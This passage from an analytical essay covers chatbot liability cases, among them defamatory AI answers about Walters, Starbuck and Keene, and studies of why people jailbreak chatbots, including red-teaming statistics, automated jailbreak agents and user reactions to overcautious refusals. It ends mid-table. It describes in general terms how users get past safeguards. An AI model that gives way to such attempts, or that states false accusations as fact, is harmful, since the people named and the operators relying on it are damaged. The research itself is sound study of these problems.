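Rivers calculated that the two bereavement fares would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. He put what Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two ticket prices actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

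The Air Canada decision shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. People often cite it as a warning about generative AI, but it doesn't show that freeform output caused the mistake. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and an employee may well have written the misleading sentence in advance. If so, the airline could fix the problem by correcting that sentence, whereas a generative chatbot might repeat a mistake in different words after its operator had corrected one wrong answer.

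The case also depended on whether the customer had reasonably relied on the bot's promise. A customer who had tricked the bot into making the promise, as someone did with a car dealer's bot, would find reasonable reliance much harder to show.

### Defamation suits in 2026

Defamation is a false statement to others that damages a person's reputation. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 shields search engines and websites from most liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discussed why that protection doesn't cover text that an AI system generates.

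German courts disagree about whose statement AI-generated text is. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes three 2026 rulings on the AI-generated answers in Google Search. In May, a Munich court held Google directly liable for answers that tied two publishers to fraud, a claim that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google appealed and then settled. In September, a court in Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning and ordered Google to stop spreading an answer that linked a local doctor to a criminal case. The case was real but involved a different man who, like the doctor, was a former university professor. In June, however, a Berlin court had treated such answers as a new format of search result. That case was a trademark dispute in which the summary accurately repeated what other sites said, so the rulings conflict less than they first appear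 to.

American plaintiffs have had less success. The Daily Record (2025) reported in November 2025 that none had yet won a suit of this kind. The first known decision went to OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected Walters's claim on three independent grounds:

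- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact, because the journalist knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters hadn't shown any damage for which he could recover money.

The reply had one known reader, who didn't believe it, but Google's answers about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, reached more people. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers left after reading in search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it. The company is suing Google for more than $100 million. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court returned the case to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

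Two other suits against Google survived motions to dismiss in 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the whole suit continue (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She did not find that Google had defamed him, and Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

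Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 statements. He replied that two people had approached him about false claims from Google's AI and that, according to the AI's output, it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up. The objection seems right as a matter of evidence, since the chatbot could have made up the number of users too. But Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and Adams noted that Starbuck might have difficulty proving it later.

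As a public figure, he will also have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His best argument may be that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements appeared. A newspaper that receives such a letter can correct the article, but Google would have to stop its models from producing the same accusation in new words. Adams postponed the question of what Google knew and could have done until the parties have exchanged evidence.

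James Keene's suit in Illinois raises the same issue. According to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he had murdered three women and was serving a life sentence. He had actually served 17 months for a marijuana offence, and the software seems to have confused him with a suspected serial killer he met in prison. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact. On 14 September 2026 the court let part of the suit go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed a month later, alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September.

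The disclaimer argument is weaker for a search page than it was in Walters's case. Google puts the summaries at the top of the results so that people will read and use them, and most of those people haven't already watched the system fail. Tedone also expects the argument to weaken as people rely more on AI.

### Why nobody can define "harmful"

These cases also show why software has trouble recognising a harmful reply. "He has a criminal record" is defamatory if false but may be useful if true. The sentence about refunds would have been a good answer from an airline with a different policy. Whether a phone number is private, or whether instructions for a weapon would work, also depends on facts outside the reply. Rando and colleagues observe that people without expert knowledge struggle too when judging whether supposed instructions would produce a usable bomb.

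Researchers first counted successful jailbreaks by word matching, such as checking whether the reply contained a stock refusal phrase. This test counts a page of nonsense as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, and it counts a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't help" as a defence even if harmful material follows. Searching for forbidden words instead would flag a historian quoting a racist speech and miss polite instructions for fraud.

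Most researchers now give the reply to a second language model, the *judge*, and ask it whether the reply is harmful. A judge can recognise a threat that contains no rude words. But Rando and colleagues call this circular, because it hands the unsolved problem of defining harm to another model. They add that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless, and that an attacker might fool the judge as well as the chatbot.

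A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot produces 100 harmful replies, and the operator's output filter catches 90 and lets 10 through. If the researchers' judge works much like the filter, it will probably miss the same 10, and the filter will appear to have stopped every harmful reply.

More careful judges would make fewer of these errors. But a judge that sees only the text still lacks the facts that made the statements about Keene false, and it has no information about who will read the reply or what they'll do with it.

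### The person who prompts and the person affected

The *prompter* is the person whose message leads to the reply, and the *affected person* is whoever the reply harms. In Keene's case, the prompters were people searching for his name, and he was the affected person. Moffatt was both the prompter and the affected person.

When a user gets a chatbot to repeat the user's own offensive sentence in a private chat, nobody is worse off, although a test that checks only the reply will record a failure. If the chatbot posts its replies on a company's public account, the same prompt and reply do affect someone, because strangers see the sentence under the company's name.

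A user who spends twenty turns provoking a chatbot until it insults them is a harder case. If the operator forbids insults, this is a jailbreak, and it reveals a weakness in the model. But the user wanted the insult and worked for it, so it's hard to call them a victim. The user in Kentucky's lawsuit was also both the prompter and the person affected, but nothing in the state's account suggests that they wanted abuse. A reply can therefore harm the person who prompted it, but it also matters whether they asked for what they got and how much effort it took.

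If the same insult appears publicly and is aimed at somebody else, that person did not ask for it and could not close the chat to avoid it. It may do the same harm as an insult a person typed. If the user copied it from a private chat, the user is mainly to blame, but the chatbot's developer and operator bear more of the blame if their software posted it itself. Private replies also easily become public. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed often shared what they had provoked.

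Defamation law already makes a similar distinction. A claimant has to show that a statement reached a third party, which is why Google argued about who had seen the statements about Starbuck. If he had been the only reader, he would have had no claim, however vile the accusations. English law would also require him to show serious harm to his reputation, which Tedone thinks would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

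The line is much less useful when a chatbot helps with wrongdoing. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to poison a person may be the reply's only reader and happy with it, but the intended victim is the one at risk. The line is also incomplete for prompt injection. When a seller's hidden recommendation misleads a customer, the customer is both the prompter and the person affected, while the seller, who is the attacker, is neither.

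### Harm from a label

Freeform output does not make a system more harmful in general. Classifiers have caused far worse harm than a chatbot's offensive joke. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software matched him to an image from a shop's camera. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, in a scandal in which it wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay money.

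The usual reply is that the harm in such cases comes from a decision based on the label. Police officers arrested Williams because of the software's match, though they could have checked where he had been on the day of the theft. But an insult or a leaked phone number does harm as soon as somebody reads it, without any such decision.

That reply is only partly convincing. A label can be an insult in itself, as Google found in 2015 when its photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing the label, which it could do only because the software chose from a fixed list. And many harms from chatbots also depend on a person's decision. Moffatt bought two tickets, Wolf River's customers cancelled, and someone has to use a recipe for poison before it harms anyone.

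The text of a book can also cause harm. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article from an American free-speech group, describes two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia in 1988 and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. An appeal court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it feared discouraging people from sharing ideas. FIRE thinks the same principle should protect much of the information chatbots provide, but accepts that it may not fit a system that also acts as a companion, represents a business or takes actions by itself.

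The more important difference is who makes the decision. A police force that uses face recognition can require its officers to find other evidence before an arrest, but a shop can't supervise the decisions of everyone who reads its chatbot's replies. The argument's second premise therefore holds in a modest form. Freeform output allows more kinds of harm, to more kinds of people, with fewer chances for the operator to intervene, though the individual harms needn't be worse.

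Freeform output also lets an attacker get what they want from the reply itself. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot has the text they wanted at once, whether that is instructions for a crime or just a rude poem, whereas a spammer who fools a filter still needs someone to open the message and buy something.

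## Plain language: why an attempt costs almost nothing

An attacker normally has to run a program to alter a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual method computes a *gradient*, a list showing how a small change to each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the gradient exactly. Without one, the attacker can submit many slightly different pictures and use the classifier's answers to estimate what to change next.

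Anyone with an account can attack a chatbot by typing a sentence, and the reply arrives in seconds. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the problems that chatbot users report, quotes a user of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek who found it "hilarious how quickly off the rails it can get". This quick feedback helps most with the least dangerous requests, because a user who wanted a rude poem can tell immediately whether the attempt worked, while a non-expert who wanted instructions for a weapon often can't.

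### How criminals get past classifiers

This comparison uses the attackers in research papers, but criminals seem to work differently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that they could trace to inputs computed to fool a model. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing sites, which are fake websites that steal passwords and card numbers. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

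*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how people perceive such pages, shows one with a blurry logo and one with an odd background pattern. It also warns that only the scammers could confirm why they made the pages that way. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title either, and an incident database would miss any attack that went unnoticed. But in at least one neighbouring field, no counterexample seems to have appeared. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for intruders, still cites their finding and adds that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a system designed to answer their queries.

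Before chatbots, simple methods were common and criminals mostly did no mathematics, so plain language didn't free them from it. Premise 3 of the argument therefore overstates the change if it starts from the laboratory attacker.

Chatbots did change how much else an attack requires. A jailbreaker needs only the chat window and sees the result there, whereas a phisher needs a fake website and somewhere to host it, and may also have trouble finding out what went wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, for example, as a series of layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block bulk attempts, and the verdict is not instantaneous.

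Researchers usually leave out the time an attacker spends thinking when they measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Typing a message to a chatbot takes seconds, but working out what to type may take much longer.

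### Ninety-two people and one request

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested whether ordinary users can work out how to jailbreak a chatbot. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to get GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Half were "novices", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and half were "experts", who rated theirs at 6 or more. The researchers told all the participants what a jailbreak is but showed them no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

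Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the experts started by simply asking for the story, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and these failed too. But many participants later succeeded, including novices who came up with their own approaches. The novices' prompts were more varied than the experts', perhaps because the experts were imitating jailbreaks they had already seen. The experts still succeeded more often and got more detailed stories, and some novices never succeeded.

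Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but access to it made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't need the help. They may be right, but with only 46 people with access and 46 without, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The study shows that a person without training can jailbreak a chatbot, though a sentence alone was not enough. The study probably makes jailbreaking look easier than it is now. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and in the same researchers' other tests, jailbreaks worked more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. Misinformation was also one of the easier things to obtain in those tests. Nearly two thirds of the participants were under 26, and all of them had used ChatGPT before.

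### People against programs

Programs find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but Rando and colleagues argue that the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts. A program can follow the gradient to alter a picture in tiny steps, but it can't change one word into another that way. It also needs a goal that it can calculate, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". Many successful jailbreaks instead rely on persuasion or a long conversation, and people already know how to do both. If Rando and colleagues are right, the best attackers often work in plain language, which amateurs can use too.

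The evidence Rando and colleagues cite for this dates from 2024, and later results are mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, all on a practice platform run by the researchers' own company, Dreadnode. People who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, and people who worked by hand 47.6 percent. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in effort. The researchers first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure.

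*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared people with an automated search on 29 matched tests of whether an AI assistant would follow planted instructions. At least one person succeeded on every test, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. However, up to several hundred people had tried each test, and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 tests. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

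A large crowd therefore still beat the program, but most individuals might not. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the most capable language models now attack about as well as experienced human red teamers, although people still find some methods that automated systems miss. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 security challenges. The best models solved up to 61 percent of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on the difficult ones.

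*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) argues that automated jailbreaking isn't limited to people who can program. The researchers had four widely available models try to jailbreak nine others without supervision, and concluded that jailbreaking has become "an inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". The results depended heavily on the target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the most harmful grade of reply for 2.86 percent of the test requests, and DeepSeek-V3 for 90 percent. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the attacking models through extensive testing. A non-expert would have to repeat that work or copy somebody else's, but the instructions were in plain language.

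### When a person decides to try

A simple model connects the cost of an attempt to the motives behind it. A person tries when

p × B + E > c,

where p is the chance of success, B is the gain from success, E is the enjoyment of trying and c is the cost. The cost includes time, money, any skill the person has to acquire and the risk of punishment, such as losing an account. A person collects B only by succeeding but gets E either way.

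Suppose that an attack on a classifier takes two days of work, worth $400, and has a 1 in 10 chance of success. Someone who doesn't enjoy the work needs a prize of more than $4,000. Someone who gets $5 worth of fun from it still needs more than $3,950, so the fun barely matters. Now suppose that an attempt on a chatbot takes a minute, worth 20 cents, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Someone who doesn't enjoy it needs a prize of more than $200, but someone who gets 50 cents' worth of fun will try even with no prize and no chance of success.

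The fall in cost changes who attacks as well as how many people do. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom five are criminals who each expect to make an average of $1,000 from an attack, and 300 would get only that 50 cents' worth of fun. At a cost of $400, only the five criminals try. At 20 cents, the 300 join them, so more than 98 percent of the 305 attackers are doing it for fun. There may also be more criminals, because a crime with an expected return of $2 is now worth attempting.

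Attacking for fun is older than chatbots. Inie and colleagues note that breaking the copy protection on games was a hobby for many people, although it took specialised knowledge. For those hobbyists, E must have been large enough to outweigh a substantial c. When an attempt takes little effort, a passing whim is enough to motivate it.

The records from Dreadnode's platform fit the model fairly well. People made 55,201 attempts at the hardest challenge, though only 0.03 percent succeeded, and 41.1 percent of users never solved any challenge. Users spent a median of about 42 minutes on challenges they failed and 22 minutes on those they solved. Besides enjoyment, recognition could explain this persistence, because the platform has also hosted official competitions. Hard challenges would also collect more attempts whatever people's motives, because people stop trying a challenge once they solve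 it.

People don't calculate p × B before typing a rude request, and the four quantities aren't independent. If no attempt ever succeeds, trying may stop being fun, in which case E falls along with p. An operator can also raise c, for example by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. The model is most useful for seeing which attackers a given change would affect. Halving p halves the expected gain of someone who wants money but doesn't directly affect someone who just enjoys trying.

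### A million users

Even a small chance of success matters when enough people try. Take a hypothetical chatbot with one million users, of whom a quarter try to jailbreak it once. (The fraction is realistic for regular users who have ever tried: Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found about a quarter among British adults who used chatbots weekly.) That makes 250,000 attempts. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

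1 − (1 − p)^250,000.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 in 25 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If attackers make about 250,000 attempts, a developer who cuts the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 99 percent of the successes, but at least one attempt will probably still succeed. To reduce the chance of any success to 1 percent, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 1 in 25 million. A test with a few hundred prompts couldn't distinguish that rate from 1 in 100,000, because most likely no prompt would succeed at either rate.

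Mulla and colleagues found that 1.97 percent of the attempts they analysed succeeded. At that rate, 250,000 attempts would produce almost 5,000 successes. Even the 0.03 percent rate for the hardest challenge would produce 75. But people build such challenges to be beaten, so these rates are weak evidence of how often attacks on a commercial chatbot would succeed.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. All the users are attacking the same model, so if one person can find a weakness, others probably can too. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the chatbot has a flaw that 1 in 1,000 attempts would exploit, and that otherwise no attempt can succeed. The average success rate is still 1 in 100,000, with 2.5 expected successes. But the chance of at least one success is now only about 1 percent, and if the flaw exists, the developer should expect 250 successes.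 The 92 percent figure therefore holds only if attempts succeed independently of one another, which we can't tell from the success rate alone.

People also try more than once. Fewer than 2 percent of single attempts on Dreadnode's platform worked, but users eventually solved 48.79 percent of the challenges they took on. One user made 37,698 attempts. When someone succeeds, others can copy the prompt, so p may rise sharply for everyone until the developer blocks that prompt.

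Finally, the calculation counts every success equally. If 249 of the 250 successes are rude poems and the other is a working recipe for a poison, nearly all the potential harm comes from that one reply. The success rate for rude poems may also differ greatly from the rate for poison recipes, since a developer can put far more effort into preventing the recipes. Estimating the danger would require knowing, for each kind of request, the success rate, how many people make it, and what they would do with the answer.

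## Curiosity: testing what a chatbot will do

Curiosity, as a motive for attacking a chatbot, is the wish to learn what it will do. It differs from mischief, which is amusement at someone's expense, and from wanting the answer the chatbot refuses to give. Suppose three people ask a shop's chatbot for a rude poem about the shop's owner. The first wonders whether it will write one, the second wants to embarrass the owner online, and the third needs a poem for the owner's retirement party. If the chatbot refuses, only the first gets what they wanted, because they have learned how it responds.

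In the previous section's model of when people try an attack, curiosity therefore belongs mostly to E, the reward that doesn't depend on success. A spam filter offers little of this reward because it usually doesn't reply, whereas a chatbot answers every attempt, and nobody knows in advance what it will say.

Fun can go with either curiosity or mischief. Laughing at an absurd reply in a private chat counts as curiosity here because it isn't at anyone's expense.

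### Twenty-eight interviews

The most detailed account of these motives comes from Inie and colleagues, who held 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. They followed up names that participants suggested, and stopped at 28 because new interviews were adding little. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk.

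The interviewers did not reveal the study's aims at the start. They asked participants what they did, why they did it and what they called it, and invited them to share their screens and demonstrate. The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, about 57 minutes per person.

Inie and colleagues analysed the recordings with *grounded theory*, a method for building an explanation from interviews when researchers don't yet know enough to state a hypothesis. They read the transcripts and attached short labels to anything of interest, using 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages. They then grouped the labels into 16 categories, such as "motivation" and "community", and worked out how the categories fitted together, with the activity at the centre and its causes, methods, setting and consequences around it. One interviewee joined the researchers for the analysis, bringing an insider's knowledge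 but also a stake in how the activity would look.

The method isn't meant to produce percentages, and the researchers mostly avoided numbers, but they defined "most" as more than 14 participants and "many" as 7 to 13. Most participants attacked the models simply for fun, many named curiosity or play as a major motive, and many were also worried about harm.

Curious participants often began with a question rather than a plan. One would wonder "would it do this?" and then unintentionally spend an hour or two trying variations. Another wanted to understand how the technology would affect him, and some were artists exploring a new medium. One participant who failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters asked instead for a scene in which they discussed their feelings, which he found much funnier than the fight would have been.

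Some participants preferred a fixed goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. One participant set challenges like these for friends and family. Another goal in the same game was a recipe for methamphetamine. Nothing suggests that the player wanted to make the drug, but a player who succeeds still gets the recipe.

The participants who worried about harm wanted to expose weaknesses before someone exploited them. One hoped to convince the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control, because their safeguards would fail at once against a clever opponent. Several worried less about offensive language, which got most of the press attention, than about misinformation, automated hacking and products that an outsider could hijack with a single sentence. A few participants attacked models for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned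 the recognition they got for sharing a good result.

Inie and colleagues named the activity "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined it as non-malicious. All their participants denied wanting to do harm, though the researchers acknowledge that few people would confess to a crime in an interview. They also limited the study to people who share their work openly. The definition and the sample therefore both exclude fraudsters who jailbreak chatbots secretly, and the study can't be used to estimate how many there are.

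The finding about fun and curiosity is less circular, because the people who posted jailbreaks openly could have wanted mainly money or a job, and most didn't. Still, they were enthusiasts talking about a product that was only weeks old. Ordinary users may have different motives, and the enthusiasts' own motives may not last as the novelty wears off.

### A survey of British users

To survey ordinary chatbot users, Grosse and Ebert recruited 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least weekly, and 1,043 of them completed a longer questionnaire. The researchers dropped 137 who had failed an attention check, answered too quickly or later said they didn't use chatbots. Of the remaining 906, 93 percent used ChatGPT.

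The questionnaire asked about jailbreaking without using the word, since many people do it without knowing the term. It first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Of the 834 people with a recorded answer, 483 said never, 186 said once and 165 said several times. It then asked those who remembered a refusal whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". Of the 338 who answered, 107 said no, 114 said once and 117 said several times, so 231 people had tried.

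Grosse and Ebert describe these people as a fourth of regular users and as 28 percent of the sample. The figures come from dividing 231 by different totals.

| Group | People | Share who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the analysis | 906 | 25% |
| People who answered the question about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| People who remembered a refusal and answered the follow-up | 338 | 68% |

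Weekly users made up 36 percent of the adults screened, so the 231 correspond to about 9 percent of British adults. The true figure could be higher, because people who use chatbots less often may have tried too.

Not all of the 231 are jailbreakers, however. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer, gets a refusal and explains that a process is a program would truthfully answer yes to the second question. One respondent wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had trouble with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert deliberately chose a broad definition, covering any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. The second question was a follow-up for people who had seen a refusal, so it also missed some jailbreakers, those who got past the rules at the first attempt and were never refused.

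When Grosse and Ebert asked for reasons, 129 people chose exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 chose fun or entertainment, and 120 chose getting information they wanted. Each reason applied to just over half of the 231 people, who could choose more than one. Of these people, 65 chose two of the reasons and 38 chose all three. The researchers had started with two possible motives and added the testing of boundaries after volunteers who tried out the questionnaire suggested it.

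These options didn't separate curiosity from mischief, because "fun or entertainment" covered both a private joke and a prank on someone else. The information people wanted could have been a scene for a novel or help with a fraud. No option mentioned harm, though few people would have chosen one that did.

The survey gives the interviews some support. A third of the men in the sample had tried, compared with 16 percent of the women. Inie and colleagues had wondered whether they had few women among their participants because men and women differ in how much they like to tinker with technology. The survey result is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it. When Grosse and Ebert considered the characteristics they tested together, none of them, including gender, reliably predicted who would try.

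The newest users and those who had used chatbots longest were both more likely to have tried than the people in between. Long-term users have had more time to try, so their higher rate doesn't prove lasting interest. The new users' rate is more informative, because it suggests that chatbots can arouse curiosity in people who are new to them even when the technology itself is no longer new.

### After a refusal

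A refusal can turn an ordinary user into an attacker. The user learns that a rule exists and roughly what it covers, and can then reword the request and try again. A curious person may find the rule more interesting than the original request.

Two thirds of the people who remembered a refusal and answered the follow-up had tried to get round it, but Grosse and Ebert had no comparison group, which records of real conversations provide. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access. About 44 percent of the requests were explicit, meaning they involved sex, fetishes or crude bodily humour. The models refused about 23 percent of the explicit requests and 1.9 percent of the rest.

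Deshmukh and colleagues counted how often users who made a sensitive request sent the same text again within two hours. After a refusal, 17 percent of the next prompts were repeats, compared with 8 percent after any other reply. They compared each user's behaviour after both kinds of reply, so the difference can't simply reflect more persistent people getting more refusals. But because the repeats used the same wording, they may show impatience more than interest in the chatbot's limits.

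The same records also contain evidence that refusals are not the main trigger for jailbreaking. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar prompts into trees, with the first version at the root and the user's revisions as branches. In 83.1 percent of the trees that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first jailbreak prompt was the root. They conclude that users typically jailbreak from the start rather than in response to a refusal.

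That figure probably overstates the case. The researchers left out prompts of fewer than 20 words, so a short request that was refused would not appear in the data. They also put two prompts in the same tree only if the wording overlapped heavily. A user who made a plain request, was refused and then pasted in a long jailbreak found online would have started a new tree, with the jailbreak at its root. Users who start with a jailbreak may also have learned to do so from earlier refusals.

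Many of these users seem to have wanted the story more than knowledge about the chatbot. Even without a refusal, the same users' explicit trees were 1.54 times as large as their other trees, so something other than the challenge of a refusal kept them going. However, the users' motives aren't recorded, and these users may not be typical because they chose a free service that published their conversations.

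Psychologists have a theory about why prohibiting something might make people try harder to do it. *Reactance*, a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is an unpleasant state people experience when something threatens or removes a freedom they believed they had. It motivates them to get the freedom back, even when resistance does them no good. According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, an article on resistance to change, reactance appears as a stronger desire for the restricted behaviour or as attempts to engage in it.

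The classic example is from 1972, when Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned laundry detergents containing phosphates. *Counterfinality*, an article on how people judge the means to a goal, recounts that residents smuggled them in from neighbouring counties or bought huge quantities. People in Miami also rated phosphate detergents as better at cleaning than did people in Tampa, where they were still legal. *Beyond Healthiness*, a study of food labels, summarises other research in which shoppers liked a product more after learning that it was unexpectedly unavailable.

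According to reactance theory, people feel reactance only when they lose a freedom they believed they had. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions probably expects a refusal and so loses no such freedom, but a novelist who can't get a murder scene written may feel that the chatbot has taken something away. If so, reactance should be strongest after mistaken or overcautious refusals, among the people least likely to want anything harmful.

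Research on how people react to refusals gives this prediction only weak support. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested different ways of responding to sensitive requests and found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. But the user's intent explained only 0.04 percent of the variation in judgments about how the chatbot ought to behave, while the type of response explained about 22 percent. If people resent refusals mainly when the request was innocent, intent should have mattered more. However, these judgments were about what the chatbot should do, so they don't show whether anyone would try again after a refusal.

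People also dislike refusals that don't prohibit anything. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 questions with answers. Some answers were true, some were false, and in most versions of the experiment the system sometimes said that it was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system said only that it was unable to answer, so reactance to a prohibition probably doesn't explain their dissatisfaction. Much of the irritation may come from not getting an answer.

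No experiment seems to have directly measured reactance to a chatbot's refusals. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) came close by studying reactance to the style of a chatbot's feedback to people trying to change their habits. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, observes that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or gives up. Nobody has established how many users do each, or how many of those who escalate are curious, annoyed or determined to get the answer.

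The evidence suggests that refusals make some people try again, but many jailbreak attempts don't begin with a refusal, and reactance is only one of several possible reasons for those that do. The shop could face fewer attempts that follow a refusal if it refused fewer harmless requests.

### Exploration or attack

Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of what they found better than "jailbreaking" does. When Inie and colleagues asked their interviewees what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and only two said "jailbreaking". Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

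The survey only partly supports the suggestion. Of the 231 people who had tried, 129 said they were exploring, but 102 didn't choose that reason. Exploring can also be a reason for jailbreaking, so the two terms don't exclude each other. A person who deliberately gets a chatbot to break its operator's rules has jailbroken it, even out of pure curiosity, and is an attacker by the definition in the first section.

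Grosse and Ebert's doubt has more force when no rule forbade the output. A user who clears up a misunderstanding hasn't attacked anything, because the chatbot had misapplied its own rules. The gory scene is less clear, because its status depends on the operator's rules. If the operator forbids graphic violence, persuading the chatbot to write it is a jailbreak, although a harmless one. If the operator allows it in fiction, the user has only corrected a mistake. The user may be unable to tell which is the case, since operators often keep the system prompt confidential.

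*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who jailbreak social media accounts that they suspect of being automated, in order to expose them. They want to find something out, and whoever runs the account forbids it, so they are attackers in the technical sense. But if the account spreads propaganda while posing as a person, most people would side with them. Calling something an attack means only that it breaks the operator's rules, and those rules may not deserve protection.

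Professionals disagree about the activity too. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of test prompts. These people treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories, depending partly on the field they had trained in. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also criticise treating every threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, because testers may then overlook harm that arises in ordinary use, such as a model's bias against speakers of a dialect.

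An attempt made out of curiosity can still do damage, depending on what the chatbot can access. If a curious employee asks the company's assistant for a colleague's salary and it answers, the privacy breach is the same as if the employee had planned it. Grosse and Ebert also asked what people gave their chatbots access to.

| | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
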